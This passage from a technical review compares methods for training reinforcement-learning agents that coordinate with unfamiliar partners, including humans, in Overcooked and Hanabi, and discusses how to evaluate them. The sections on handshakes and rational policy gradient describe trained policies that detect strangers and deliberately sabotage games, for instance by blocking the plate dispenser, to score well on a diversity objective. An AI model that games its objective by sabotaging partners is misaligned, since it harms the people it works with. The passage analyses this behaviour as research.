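| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 6 | −81 | −3 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | −30 | −11 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 1 | 36 | 47 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 13 | 40 | 62 |

Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in the first four kitchens and the worst in the two Demo Cook kitchens. Its average cross-play scores were never negative, but most were about 20 points or less, and one correctly delivered soup is worth 20. The agents scored only 22 to 95 points with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a copy of the final agent is an unfamiliar partner because the population never included one, and that a larger population might help.

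Jha and colleagues compared FCP with self-play across many environments. In one version of their small grid game, agents could earn a reward in four ways instead of two. With partners from other seeds, FCP agents scored 0.251 on the normalised scale on the grid they had trained on, compared with 0.083 for ordinary self-play and 0.404 for agents that had trained on other grids. The FCP score fell to 0.005 when the grid changed, and FCP agents were also among those that scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Training with a population in one environment can help an agent work with new partners there, but apparently doesn't prepare it for new environments.

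The benefit of checkpoints doesn't appear everywhere either. Teiletche and colleagues trained agents from four seeds, with or without checkpoints, and tested them with scripted partners in four games. Adding checkpoints changed the average score from 1.01 to 0.93 in the rendezvous game, from 0.81 to 0.80 in a foraging game, from 1.21 to 1.27 in a predator-prey game, and from 63 to 41 in Overcooked, where results varied greatly between runs. None of these differences is clear. The scripted partners follow fixed plans rather than making clumsy mistakes, so practice with unskilled partners may matter less with them than with people. Teiletche and colleagues also used far fewer seeds, four rather than 32.

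### Measured diversity in populations of eight

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured how differently partners act in four kinds of population, each with eight policies. One consists of ordinary self-play seeds, as in Fictitious Co-Play, and another of self-play seeds trained across many generated kitchens. The other two come from methods that optimise diversity: Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP), which rewards a population for varied actions, and CoMeDi, which rewards new policies for scoring badly with earlier ones. Each cell gives the divergence of the whole population, with the divergence of its closest pair in brackets.

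| Kitchen | Seeds, one kitchen | Seeds, many kitchens | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.242 (0.067) | 0.387 (0.151) | 0.370 (0.069) | 0.389 (0.079) |
| Coordination Ring | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.245 (0.089) | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.456 (0.169) |
| Counter Circuit | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.334 (0.131) | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.493 (0.179) |
| Cramped Room | 0.261 (0.104) | 0.222 (0.093) | 0.336 (0.120) | 0.467 (0.155) |
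| Forced Coordination | 0.281 (0.112) | 0.308 (0.127) | 0.200 (0.005) | 0.342 (0.088) |
| Average divergence (smallest closest pair) | 0.309 (0.067) | 0.299 (0.089) | 0.336 (0.005) | 0.429 (0.079) |

CoMeDi's population clearly has the highest average divergence between policies, and MEP's average is only slightly higher than that of ordinary seeds. The ranking changes when populations are compared by their closest pair of policies. In Forced Coordination, two of MEP's eight policies act almost identically, while the closest two ordinary seeds are much further apart. Across all five kitchens, the seeds trained in many kitchens have the largest minimum divergence between any two policies.

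The evidence doesn't support the paper's reading of the low minimums as a sign that the methods that optimise diversity converge on a few conventions in some kitchens. Eight policies form 28 pairs, so a population can contain one pair of near-duplicates even if the other policies are not alike. The bottom row also gives only the figure for each method's worst kitchen. Averaged over the five kitchens, the closest-pair figure is highest for CoMeDi (0.134), followed by seeds from many kitchens (0.118), ordinary seeds (0.114) and MEP (0.091). Small differences could easily be due to chance, because each method has only one population per kitchen.

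The figures also don't measure how many conventions a population contains. CoMeDi's divergence is higher in Cramped Room than in Coordination Ring, even though Cramped Room seems to have few incompatible ways to play and Coordination Ring has at least two directions of travel. So some of the measured variety in Cramped Room is probably harmless or the result of sabotage.

### Seeds trained across many kitchens

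The same paper also uses policies trained with different seeds as partners in its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). CECP first trains these policies in self-play, each for three billion steps in generated kitchens. Six of them, each saved early, midway and late in training, provide 18 partners. A new agent then trains with these partners in generated kitchens, so both the partner and the kitchen vary.

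The agent must also predict the next state of the game from what it has seen so far and its own chosen action. Since the next state also depends on what the partner does, a good prediction requires the network to anticipate the partner.

In an earlier study, Jha and colleagues made the training partner's actions partly random while also changing the kitchen. Their agents averaged 28 points in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained by ordinary self-play in many kitchens. Judging by the learning curves, the random partners seem to have made training much slower. By contrast, CECP had the highest average cross-play score of all the methods tested, both in the five standard kitchens and in 100 other new ones. Coherent partners from different seeds may be easier to learn from than random ones, but CECP also added a prediction task, and removing that task clearly lowered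 its scores.

The paper then tested six methods with 73 people. Each person was assigned to one kitchen, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one 200-step game with an agent from each method, in random order. For every game, the program drew one of the method's eight agents, each trained with a different seed, so the results don't depend on a single training run. CECP agents scored significantly higher with people than agents from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi, self-play across many kitchens, and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. People also rated CECP agents as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. CECP agents had never trained in either kitchen. The other agents had trained in the one where they were tested, except those from self-play across many kitchens.

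This is strong evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show how much the partner population contributed. The closest comparison is with self-play across many kitchens, which lacks both the population and the prediction task. The trial didn't include an agent trained by self-play with the prediction task, which would have helped separate their effects.

A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal activity whether its partner came from early, middle or late in training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The agent also played differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot held two onions and the right pot, which was closer to the agent, held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent put its onion in the right pot and left the top pot to its partner, but with a poorly trained one it tended to fill the top pot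 itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking. When the agent played with people, those the classifier labelled late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average.

The paper notes that the network represents a partner's broad level of skill rather than the details of what that partner intends. The checkpoints add differences in skill to the population, and they also made the clearest difference in Strouse and colleagues' experiments. There is much less evidence that an agent has learned to recognise the conventions of different seeds.

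## Methods that make policies different on purpose

Training more seeds doesn't help when self-play almost never reaches a convention. The alternative is to change what training rewards. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes the common recipe, which for a population of N policies amounts to maximising

Σ J(πi, πi) + α × D(π1, …, πN)

The sum is the policies' total self-play score, D measures how different the policies are, and α sets how much weight that difference gets. When α is zero, the policies differ only by random seed. The main question is what D should count as a difference: unusual actions, low scores in mixed pairs, or play styles that a person would describe differently.

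### Different actions

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, introduced MEP, which rewards a population for spreading its choices over many actions. Let π̄(a | s) again be the average probability that the population gives to action a in state s. Each policy plays with its own copy, and at every step it receives

r − α log π̄(a | s)

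instead of the game's reward r. An action that the population takes with average probability 0.9 brings a bonus of about 0.1α, and one with average probability 0.1 brings 2.3α. The expected bonus is the entropy of the average policy. Zhao and colleagues chose it as a cheap substitute for comparing every policy with every other. Doubling the population doubles the work of computing the average, but it quadruples the number of comparisons.

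Teiletche and colleagues point out that this entropy has two parts, the average randomness of the individual policies and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. The bonus therefore rewards noise as well as disagreement. Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that noise can dominate. In Counter Circuit, the entropy was 0.99 with no bonus, 1.17 with α at 0.02, and 1.791 with α at 0.04 or 0.05. A cook has six actions, so the maximum entropy is ln 6, or 1.792, and the average policy was practically uniform at the two largest weights. Five policies, the number in Zhao and colleagues' demonstration video, can't reach that entropy through disagreement alone. If each always took one action in a given state, the entropy would be at most ln 5, or 1.61.

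The zero-weight population is also the fair baseline, since it has the same number of policies but no bonus. Zhao and colleagues trained final agents with each kind of population and concluded that the bonus helps when the agent plays with a network that imitates people. Their final agent also trains more often with partners it does badly with. The program ranks the partners from easiest to hardest and, in the simplest setting, draws each in proportion to its rank. With four partners, the hardest gets 40 per cent of the games and the easiest 10 per cent.

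*PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) creates an unlimited number of new partners from an MEP population by mixing its policies, which avoids training a larger population. In each training round, the partner's action probabilities are a randomly weighted average of those of several policies. But mixing a cook that circles clockwise with one that circles anticlockwise produces a cook that keeps changing direction instead of following a third convention.

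In TrajeDi, Lupu and colleagues use their trajectory measure as D and train the population together with one agent that must play well with all of it. This shared partner limits how incompatible the policies can become. The aim is a single robust agent rather than a collection of partners. A conference poster by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) gives results for Hanabi players trained with Other-Play:

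| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Best response to a pool of them | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| The same with the diversity term | 24.22 | 24.09 |

The plain pool added almost nothing, while the diversity term removed about three quarters of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play. If the two pools were the same size, this directly compares the diversity term with plain seeds. But it is weak evidence about seeds from ordinary self-play, because Other-Play had already removed conventions that depend on arbitrary colours.

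Rewarding different actions can also make the policies worse. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* trained eight Overcooked policies with a related method, ADAP, which rewards policies for giving different probabilities to the same actions. When each policy played with a copy of itself in the Coordination Ring layout, the best served almost five soups per game and the worst served none, even though the diversity weight was lower than usual.

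Policies that act differently may not follow different conventions either. The same paper shows this with a game called Blind Bandits, in which two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. They score S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left. They score a larger amount, G, only if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right and the other four choices are all left. Random players score S in a quarter of games and G in one game in 64. At the start of training, beginning with left is therefore worth S/2 and beginning with right is worth G/32, so learning favours S unless G is more than 16 times as large. Ordinary self-play typically settles on S. Pairs of policies trained with ADAP almost always did so too, because four of the six choices have no effect on whether the players score S, so policies can differ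 in those choices and still score it.

### Low scores in mixed pairs

Three methods published in 2023, LIPO, ADVERSITY and CoMeDi, count two policies as different if they do badly together. CoMeDi trains its policies one at a time, starting with ordinary self-play. Leaving out a correction described below, policy n then maximises

J(πn, πn) − α × max J(πn, πj), where the maximum is over the earlier policies πj

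The formula uses the maximum because a new policy is only worth adding if no existing one can replace it. Suppose a future partner plays like πn, and we can pick the best teammate for it from the population. Before πn joins the population, the best teammate earns the maximum in the formula. Afterwards, a copy of πn earns J(πn, πn). The expected gain is the difference between the two, multiplied by the probability of meeting such a partner.

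In Blind Bandits, any policy that settles on S also scores S when paired with the first policy, so its objective is zero when α is 1. A policy that settles on G has an objective of G. In ten runs, the second policy consistently found G, a convention that training with different random seeds alone tends to miss, however many seeds are used.

If the first policy in the matching game always chooses A, a second policy that chooses A with probability p earns p on average when paired with it. The penalty changes the second policy's objective to p² + (1 − p)² − αp, which moves the boundary between the basins of attraction from p = 0.5 to p = (2 + α)/4. With α = 1, every run that starts with p below 0.75 ends at B.

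CoMeDi takes more computing time than training separate seeds. Separate seeds can all train at once, but each CoMeDi policy has to train after the earlier ones and play games with all of them. CoMeDi also trains a network to estimate future rewards for every ordered pair of policies, including each policy with itself, which makes 64 networks for a population of eight.

### Deliberate failure with strangers

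A low cross-play score is easy to produce without learning a new convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* calls the trick a handshake and gives an example from Overcooked:

1. At the start of a game, a cook puts a plate down in an odd place.
2. If the partner is a copy of the same policy, it picks the plate up. The two then cook as usual, having lost only a few steps.
3. A partner from an earlier policy has never learned to do this, and carries on fetching onions.
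4. The untouched plate marks the partner as a stranger. The cook now spoils the game, for example by standing still until it ends.

LIPO does nothing to prevent handshakes like this one, and its objective rewards every part of them. The objective rewards soups made with a copy and penalizes soups made with an earlier policy, so any visible difference between the two kinds of game can help the new policy score higher. Self-play never leads to a state with an untouched plate, so failing there does not lower the self-play score. The two policies may cook in the same way and still look completely incompatible. Since no real partner is likely to behave like this, the new policy adds almost nothing to the population.

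CoMeDi's defence is mixed-play. Up to a random moment in the game, the program draws each player's action from either the new policy or an earlier one, and it ignores these steps in training. From then on, the new policy controls both players and trains to maximize its score. An untouched plate may now be the start of a game in which soups count in full, so a policy that spoils it risks losing reward. The full objective adds the mixed-play score, weighted by β.

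The paper tested this on Balance Beam, where two players stand on a line of five spaces. In each of two rounds, both must move one or two spaces, and they score a point for landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The first policy, from ordinary self-play, tended to break ties by going right. It averaged only 0.38 with a scripted player that breaks ties by going left, so a useful second policy would work with that player.

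| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play | Cross-play with first policy | Mixed games with a step off the line | Score with left-going player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16 per cent | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | none | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | none | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | none | 1.23 |

Among the candidates for the second policy, the one with the lowest cross-play score was the worst partner for the left-going player. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, the handshake disappeared and the second policy played perfectly with its own copy. With a weight of 1, it made exactly the same moves as the first policy in 24 per cent of games, so the weight needs tuning. Mixed-play also assumes that repeating a handshake reduces the players' reward. If they have a signal that doesn't reduce it, they can repeat that signal at every step and keep sabotaging unfamiliar partners.

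ADVERSITY was designed for Hanabi, where saboteurs can end the game by deliberately playing useless cards. Like off-belief learning, it relies on hidden information. When a policy plays with a stranger, ADVERSITY looks for hidden cards that would make the same observations plausible in self-play, and trains the policy on that reconstructed situation. The observations then no longer reveal whether the policy is playing with itself or with a stranger. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* credits ADVERSITY with very strong results in Hanabi but argues that it would fail in Overcooked. Some kitchen states arise only with a stranger, and because both cooks see everything, there is no hidden information to reinterpret.

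### People and the conventions that CoMeDi found

The CoMeDi study also tested agents with 25 people. Its final agent learned to play with a copy of itself and to imitate eight CoMeDi policies. In Coordination Ring, people averaged 3.68 soups in a 40-second game with this agent, 2.48 with one built without mixed-play, 2.24 with one built from ADAP policies, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. Eight other people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. Mixed-play helped in this trial, but the self-play agent was trained without a population, so the trial doesn't show whether eight CoMeDi policies are better than eight self-play policies trained from different seeds.

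A classifier then estimated which of the eight policies each situation from these games most resembled. The result was clear for 2,349 of 5,000 situations in Coordination Ring, and half of those matched the first policy, the one from ordinary self-play. Three of the other policies were never the best match. In Cramped Room, the first policy accounted for only 5 per cent of the clear cases, and the fifth policy for 45 per cent. The contribution of the added policies therefore seems to vary a great deal between kitchens. However, the classifier can't separate the person's habits from the agent's, because both shape every situation.

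### Requiring a policy to be useful to someone

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* argues that hiding the partner's identity isn't enough. It gives a game in which both players move once, at the same time, and receive the same reward:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural pair of conventions is A with C and B with E. Action D is worse than C whatever the other player does. But switching the first convention from C to D lowers its self-play score by only 0.1, while the score of one of the two mixed pairs falls from 0 to −1. With the paper's weight of 0.25 on cross-play, the switch raises the population's total from 2 to 2.15. The players see nothing before they move, so they have no handshake to disguise.

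The paper's solution is to require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. D fails this requirement because C does better with every partner.

Checking every possible partner is impossible, so rational policy gradient gives each policy a special training partner, called a manipulator. One update goes as follows:

1. The program copies the policies and trains each copy briefly to earn more with its manipulator.
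2. It pairs the updated copies with themselves and with one another, and computes the diversity objective from their scores.
3. It works out how a small change in each manipulator would have altered what its policy learned, and adjusts the manipulators to raise the diversity objective.
4. The real policies take one training step with the adjusted manipulators.

Only the manipulators are trained for low cross-play scores. The policies are always trained to score higher, so they have no direct incentive to sabotage. The program discards the manipulators after training.

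In Cramped Room, policies trained with the plain incompatibility objective scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 in mixed pairs, and CoMeDi policies scored 220 and 2. Policies trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 in both cases. Recordings show the incompatibility and CoMeDi policies standing in front of the plate dispenser to stop an unfamiliar partner from finishing any soup, so mixed-play did not prevent sabotage here. Yet people did very well in this kitchen with the agent built from CoMeDi policies. One likely reason is that this agent imitated only what the policies did with their own copies, so it never learned how they treat unfamiliar partners.

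The score of 240 in mixed pairs doesn't prove that Cramped Room has only one convention, because the method gives each policy a little practice with the others, which directly raises cross-play scores. The practice is meant to keep their games from becoming unfamiliar. In another test, the researchers used a manipulator to search for a partner that a fixed self-play policy couldn't work with. They found one that scored 4.6 with the policy, which usually scored 240. The self-play cook always went round its partner clockwise, and the new partner went anticlockwise. Cramped Room therefore allows at least one clash between sensible ways to play, even if separate seeds rarely produce it.

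The paper compared five runs of its method, with two policies each, to five plain self-play seeds. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the plain seeds did very badly when paired with each other, and the new policies did much better. This suggests that rational policy gradient is more useful for training robust agents than for supplying diverse partners. The paper didn't test its populations as training partners for a new agent. The incompatibility objective roughly doubled training time, the manipulators tripled it again, and the method needed large batches because its gradient estimates are noisy. The Hanabi experiments used only three or four colours.

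### Play styles described in words

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, uses a language model instead of reinforcement learning to find partners. The model reads a description of the game and proposes about twice as many play styles as needed, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in pots. In response to a second prompt, it merges these and keeps the best. It then writes each style as a short program. The program plays several games, and a model that can read images judges whether it behaved as described. If not, another model suggests corrections and the language model tries again, up to five times in all.

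Writing a PopGen program took about 8 seconds per attempt, while training a policy on a reward function written by a language model took 48 minutes. From new starting positions, the programs behaved as described in only 66 per cent of games, but that was more than the 43 per cent for the trained policies.

Teiletche and colleagues then trained a final agent with four PopGen partners and compared it with agents trained with four policies that differed only in their random seed, four MEP policies or four CoMeDi policies. Comparisons with equal numbers of partners are rare. The exception here was Fictitious Co-Play, which used four seeds plus their checkpoints, for a total of 12 partners. The four games were the rendezvous game, the foraging game, a predator-prey game in which two hunters catch rabbits alone or stags together, and Overcooked in a large open kitchen. Each cell gives the average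 score over four test partners, followed by the score with the worst of them, both averaged over five runs.

| Training partners | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 / 1.41 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 1.59 / 1.33 | 121 / 31 |
| Plain seeds | 1.01 / 0.00 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 1.21 / 1.04 | 63 / 0 |
| Seeds with checkpoints | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 1.27 / 1.07 | 41 / 0 |
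| MEP | 1.45 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 34 / 2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 / 1.40 | 0.59 / 0.49 | 1.02 / 0.64 | 86 / 11 |

PopGen has the highest figure in every column, but the evidence is strongest for predator-prey, where its lead over plain seeds is large compared with the variation between runs. In Overcooked, the standard deviation is 59 points for PopGen's average and 65 for the plain seeds' average. Most of PopGen's average there comes from its score of 341 with one test partner, which fills and starts the pots. With the two partners that only collect and serve soup, PopGen agents scored 53 and CoMeDi agents scored 141 and 112. The plain seeds were at a disadvantage in this kitchen because their training had stopped before they learned to serve soup.

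Two features of the comparison favour PopGen. Its final agent trained more often with difficult partners, as in MEP, while the agents trained with plain seeds apparently trained with each partner equally often. All the test partners were scripted programs with simple plans, such as "go to the nearest food" or "only chase stags", and no people took part. Teiletche and colleagues wrote these programs without a language model and kept them hidden from PopGen, but the programs still resemble PopGen's partners more closely than trained networks or people do.

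The number of distinct styles mattered too. In Overcooked, Teiletche and colleagues used eight partners each time but varied the number of styles among them. With one or two styles, every final agent failed completely with at least one test partner. The worst-case score rose sharply at three styles, and the measured variety stopped growing after four.

### Leading a partner as well as following

All these populations usually serve the same purpose, which is to train an agent that works out its partner's convention and follows it. Following is a poor choice if the partner could also have used a better convention. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, train an agent to find out:

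1. They train 30 or 40 policies by ordinary self-play, each with its own seed.
2. They sort these into conventions using the cross-play matrix. The researchers supply the number of conventions.
3. They train a second group of partners that can adapt. Each learns to play with policies from at least two of the conventions, but never from all of them.
4. They train the final agent with both groups.

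The final agent learns to try a more valuable convention first and see whether its partner switches. In a matching game with 20 rounds and eight actions of different value, most other agents copied a stubborn partner's action within three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent took three to six rounds to do so.

This patience helped with partners that can adapt. When every convention had a different value, the better of two ConventionPlay versions scored 66 in a rendezvous game with six landmarks, compared with 54 for agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In Task-Relay, where two workers build an object by one of five routes, the scores were 54 and 14. The scale runs to 100, but no agent could reach that because many partners can't follow the best convention. With partners that never adapt, Sriraman and colleagues reported a typical loss from probing of no more than 5 per cent.

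Their baselines also compare the populations when all conventions are worth the same and the test partners never adapt. The brackets give the number of policies in each population, and the CoMeDi column shows a version with the same kind of final agent as the others.

| Game | Fictitious Co-Play | LIPO | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 95 (40) | 96 (20) | 69 (20) | 69 (20) |
| Rendezvous | 89 (30) | 91 (12) | 52 (12) | 80 (12) |
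| Task-Relay | 90 (30) | 74 (5) | 79 (10) | 38 (10) |

Training with different random seeds did at least as well as the best other method, but it used populations two to six times as large. LIPO matched it in two of the games with at most half as many policies. These games have only five to eight conventions, which a large set of seeds can easily cover. If eight conventions are equally likely, 40 seeds cover 7.96 of them on average.

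When some conventions are more likely than others, changing how often the agent meets each one can help without a new diversity objective. Sriraman and colleagues built a matching game with ten actions divided into groups of one, one, two and six. Two actions match if they come from the same group, and a match earns the same reward in every group. With a random partner, an action from the largest group succeeds 60 per cent of the time and an action from a group of one only 10 per cent, so most seeds settled on the largest group. Choosing each training partner by drawing a convention first and then a policy that follows it, instead of drawing equally from all the policies, raised the final agent's score by up to 40 per cent when test partners were spread evenly over the four groups. The method can only give more weight to conventions that at least one seed has found.

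## Which policies to use in an evaluation

A cooperation score is an average over partners, so it means little until someone has said which partners it stands for. If D is the mix of partners that an agent π will meet, each weighted by how often it turns up, a test should estimate

average of J(π, ρ) over partners ρ drawn from D

The test set is a sample of policies that stands in for D. Researchers usually want to know whether separate runs of one method agree, whether an agent can work with agents that other people built, or whether it can work with humans. Each aim needs its own test set, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

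The score of an off-belief learning agent can depend heavily on its partners. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) paired two-player Hanabi agents from nine learning algorithms. Off-belief agents averaged 24.2 points with other runs of their own method, the highest of the nine, but only 5.2 with agents from the other eight algorithms, the lowest. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) instead paired agents with models of human players. There, an off-belief agent averaged 21.04 points and beat every other method that kept to the competition's limit on human data. The first study used level 5 of off-belief learning and the second used level 4, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 16 points.

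### New seeds of the same method

A high score with new seeds shows that a method reliably leads separate runs to compatible policies. This answers the original question of zero-shot coordination, in which designers agree on a method and then train their agents separately. The score doesn't show how well the agents would do with other kinds of partners, since they may all have learned the same habit.

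In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a game in which four agents start in the centre of a five-by-five grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, so there are 24 ways to assign the goals. Over ten seeds, agents trained with ordinary self-play averaged 990 points in self-play and 77 in cross-play. The new method, which trains an agent with partners that earn less when they go near randomly chosen states, averaged 982 and 957. Those two scores alone don't show whether the agents adjust to one another or all use the same assignment, so Kang and colleagues also report a separate "held-out" cross-play score, with partners from other training methods.

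### Other implementations

Different implementations of the same method can produce different results. Kang et al. and Gessler et al. each trained ten seeds of ordinary self-play with independent PPO in Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen. Their self-play scores were almost identical, at 200 and 199, but their cross-play scores were 10 and 138. A cross-play score from one implementation may therefore be weak evidence about the method in general.

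In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether new seeds can replace independent implementations. They trained agents with Other-Play in Yokai. They first compared three types of network and two entropy coefficients, then varied eight other details, such as PPO's λ setting. This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies, each trained for up to nine hours. They discarded the 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5 and paired the policies from the other 11.

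| Pairs of policies | Mean cross-play score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The averages differ by only 0.04 points, but if the two estimates were independent, the intervals would allow a true loss of up to about 0.33 points, or 7 per cent of the score. This is still good evidence that seeds were an adequate substitute in this setting.

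However, the result comes from only one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. It may not carry over to ordinary self-play, where a lower λ alone made Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi seeds disagree. Discarding weak implementations also removed half of the sample, including every network without memory, and a real partner may come from an implementation like the discarded ones. One team produced all the variants from a list of known PPO details. Independent teams could differ in ways that the list doesn't cover, for instance by interpreting a method's description differently.

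### Other algorithms

Lucas and Allen distinguish cross-play within one algorithm from cross-play between algorithms. Their pool contained 128 Hanabi agents, and every pairing played 2,500 games, about 41 million in all. They trained 24 of the agents with their own method, Any-Play. In this method, one player receives a random number at the start of each game, and the team earns a bonus if the other player works out the number from the first player's moves. The first player therefore learns a different style for each number, and the second learns to cooperate with all of them. They use only the second player in the test.

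The last column of the table shows scores with partners from three algorithms that were not designed for cooperation with strangers. SAD has no score there because it is one of the three.

| Agent | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Algorithms not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with the extra task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with the extra task and Other-Play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
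| SAD with the extra task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

The correlation between the first two kinds of score was only 0.24 across all nine algorithms, but it rises to 0.95 when off-belief learning is excluded. Among the other eight, an algorithm whose seeds worked well together usually worked well with the rest of the pool too.

The composition of the pool helps explain both facts. Of the 128 agents, 98 were trained partly with SAD, so a score with "other algorithms" mostly measures how well an agent plays with relatives of SAD. Most of the algorithms belong to the SAD family, but off-belief learning does not. A high score shows that an agent can work with several kinds of separately designed agents, but not that it can work with kinds outside the pool. Lucas and Allen warn that scores from different pools are not comparable, and that a pool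 full of methods designed for coordination could favour such methods. They added the last column to reduce that bias. The best agent in that column averaged only 7.4 points out of 25.

### Scripted partners

When a programmer writes a partner's rules by hand, testers know exactly what the partner is trying to do, which makes failures easier to explain. For example, an agent that scores nothing with Teiletche and colleagues' "stag only" hunter has failed to join a hunt that needs two players. A high score shows that the agent can handle the scripted behaviours, but not how often real partners behave that way or how the agent would handle a behaviour nobody thought to script.

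Scripted partners can be a harder test than trained ones. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested two methods that are meant to adapt to a partner during play. In familiar kitchens, both methods did moderately better with new partners trained by reinforcement learning than with scripted ones. Neither method adapted much to either kind of partner.

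Scripted policies aren't always independent of training either. For the main tests of their ConventionPlay agent, Sriraman and colleagues wrote policies to match the conventions they had seen in the training population, so those tests can't show what the agent does with an unfamiliar convention.

### Partners that need different responses

Partners can behave differently and still need the same kind of teammate. ZSC-Eval, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues, therefore selects test partners by what their best responses do:

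1. The program draws a random reward function that adds bonuses or penalties for certain events to the game's own reward. One player trains with this function while the other trains with the ordinary reward. The result is a partner with preferences of its own and an approximate best response to it.
2. The program counts how often each event happens when the best response plays with its partner. This gives a list of numbers, θi, for partner i.
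3. It computes K(i, j) = θi · θj for every two candidates and searches for the group whose table K has the largest determinant.
4. It adds earlier checkpoints of the chosen partners, from a stage when they earned about half as much with their best responses.

For two partners, the determinant is K(1, 1) × K(2, 2) − K(1, 2)². If both lists have length 1, the determinant is 0 when the two best responses do the same things in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no events in common. Maximising it therefore avoids a test set in which all the partners have the same best response.

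ZSC-Eval also scores agents differently, dividing what an agent earns with a partner by what that partner's best response earns. An agent that earns 60 points scores 0.75 if the best response earns 80, but only 0.3 if it earns 200. On this scale, current methods did worse with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones, and larger training populations helped less with the skilled ones.

Wang and colleagues then ranked five training methods by their results with people and compared this ranking with the rankings from three test sets. The table gives each test set's rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order.

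| Kitchen | ZSC-Eval partners | Model of human play | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Plain self-play ranked last with every set of test partners and with people, so the rankings differ only among the other four methods. In Counter Circuit, the method by Yu and colleagues that gives partners hidden preferences ranked first with people but fourth with self-play agents. A designer who relied on the self-play ranking would have rejected the agent that people did best with.

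The comparison favours ZSC-Eval, but it covers only two kitchens and five methods. With so few methods, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.10. Yu and colleagues' method may also have an advantage, since it trains with partners that resemble ZSC-Eval's test partners. ZSC-Eval ranked it one place higher than people did in Coordination Ring, though both ranked it first in Counter Circuit.

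A high score shows that an agent can play several different roles well. But someone has to choose the events by hand, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not represent the partners an agent will eventually meet. The partners are also selected for variety, so the test set doesn't reflect how common each kind of partner is.

### Models of human play, and people

Dizdarević and colleagues built four models of Hanabi players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games, from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live. They first trained networks to predict the next human move. These imitators often failed in unfamiliar positions, and the three-player ones scored zero in 66 and 76 per cent of their games. The researchers then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator's choices. After self-play, all four models scored zero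 in fewer than one game in 200. The two-player models each still predicted 63 per cent of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the imitators they started from.

The models stay on a server so that nobody can train with them. Entrants register in advance, get a single run of 1,000 games, and may train on only 3,079 of the human games. This limit lowers the scores of one baseline method, which trains an agent to play well with an imitator. With two players, the method scored 19.41 when the imitator learned from the released games and 22.59 when it learned from the full collection. With three players, the scores were 11.89 and 18.80. Part of the gain comes from the extra data, and part probably comes from training on the same data as the test partners.

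A high score is good evidence that an agent can work with players from this website. All the games follow the H-group conventions, a set of strategies popular there. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that players combine these strategies in many ways, so the data still contain a variety of styles. But the two models for each team size also play well with each other, so the test may cover only one family of conventions. Knowing those conventions can raise an agent's score, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, an older language model. Adding a description of them to its prompt raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91, but made almost no difference with three players. Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing the models with real people to future work.

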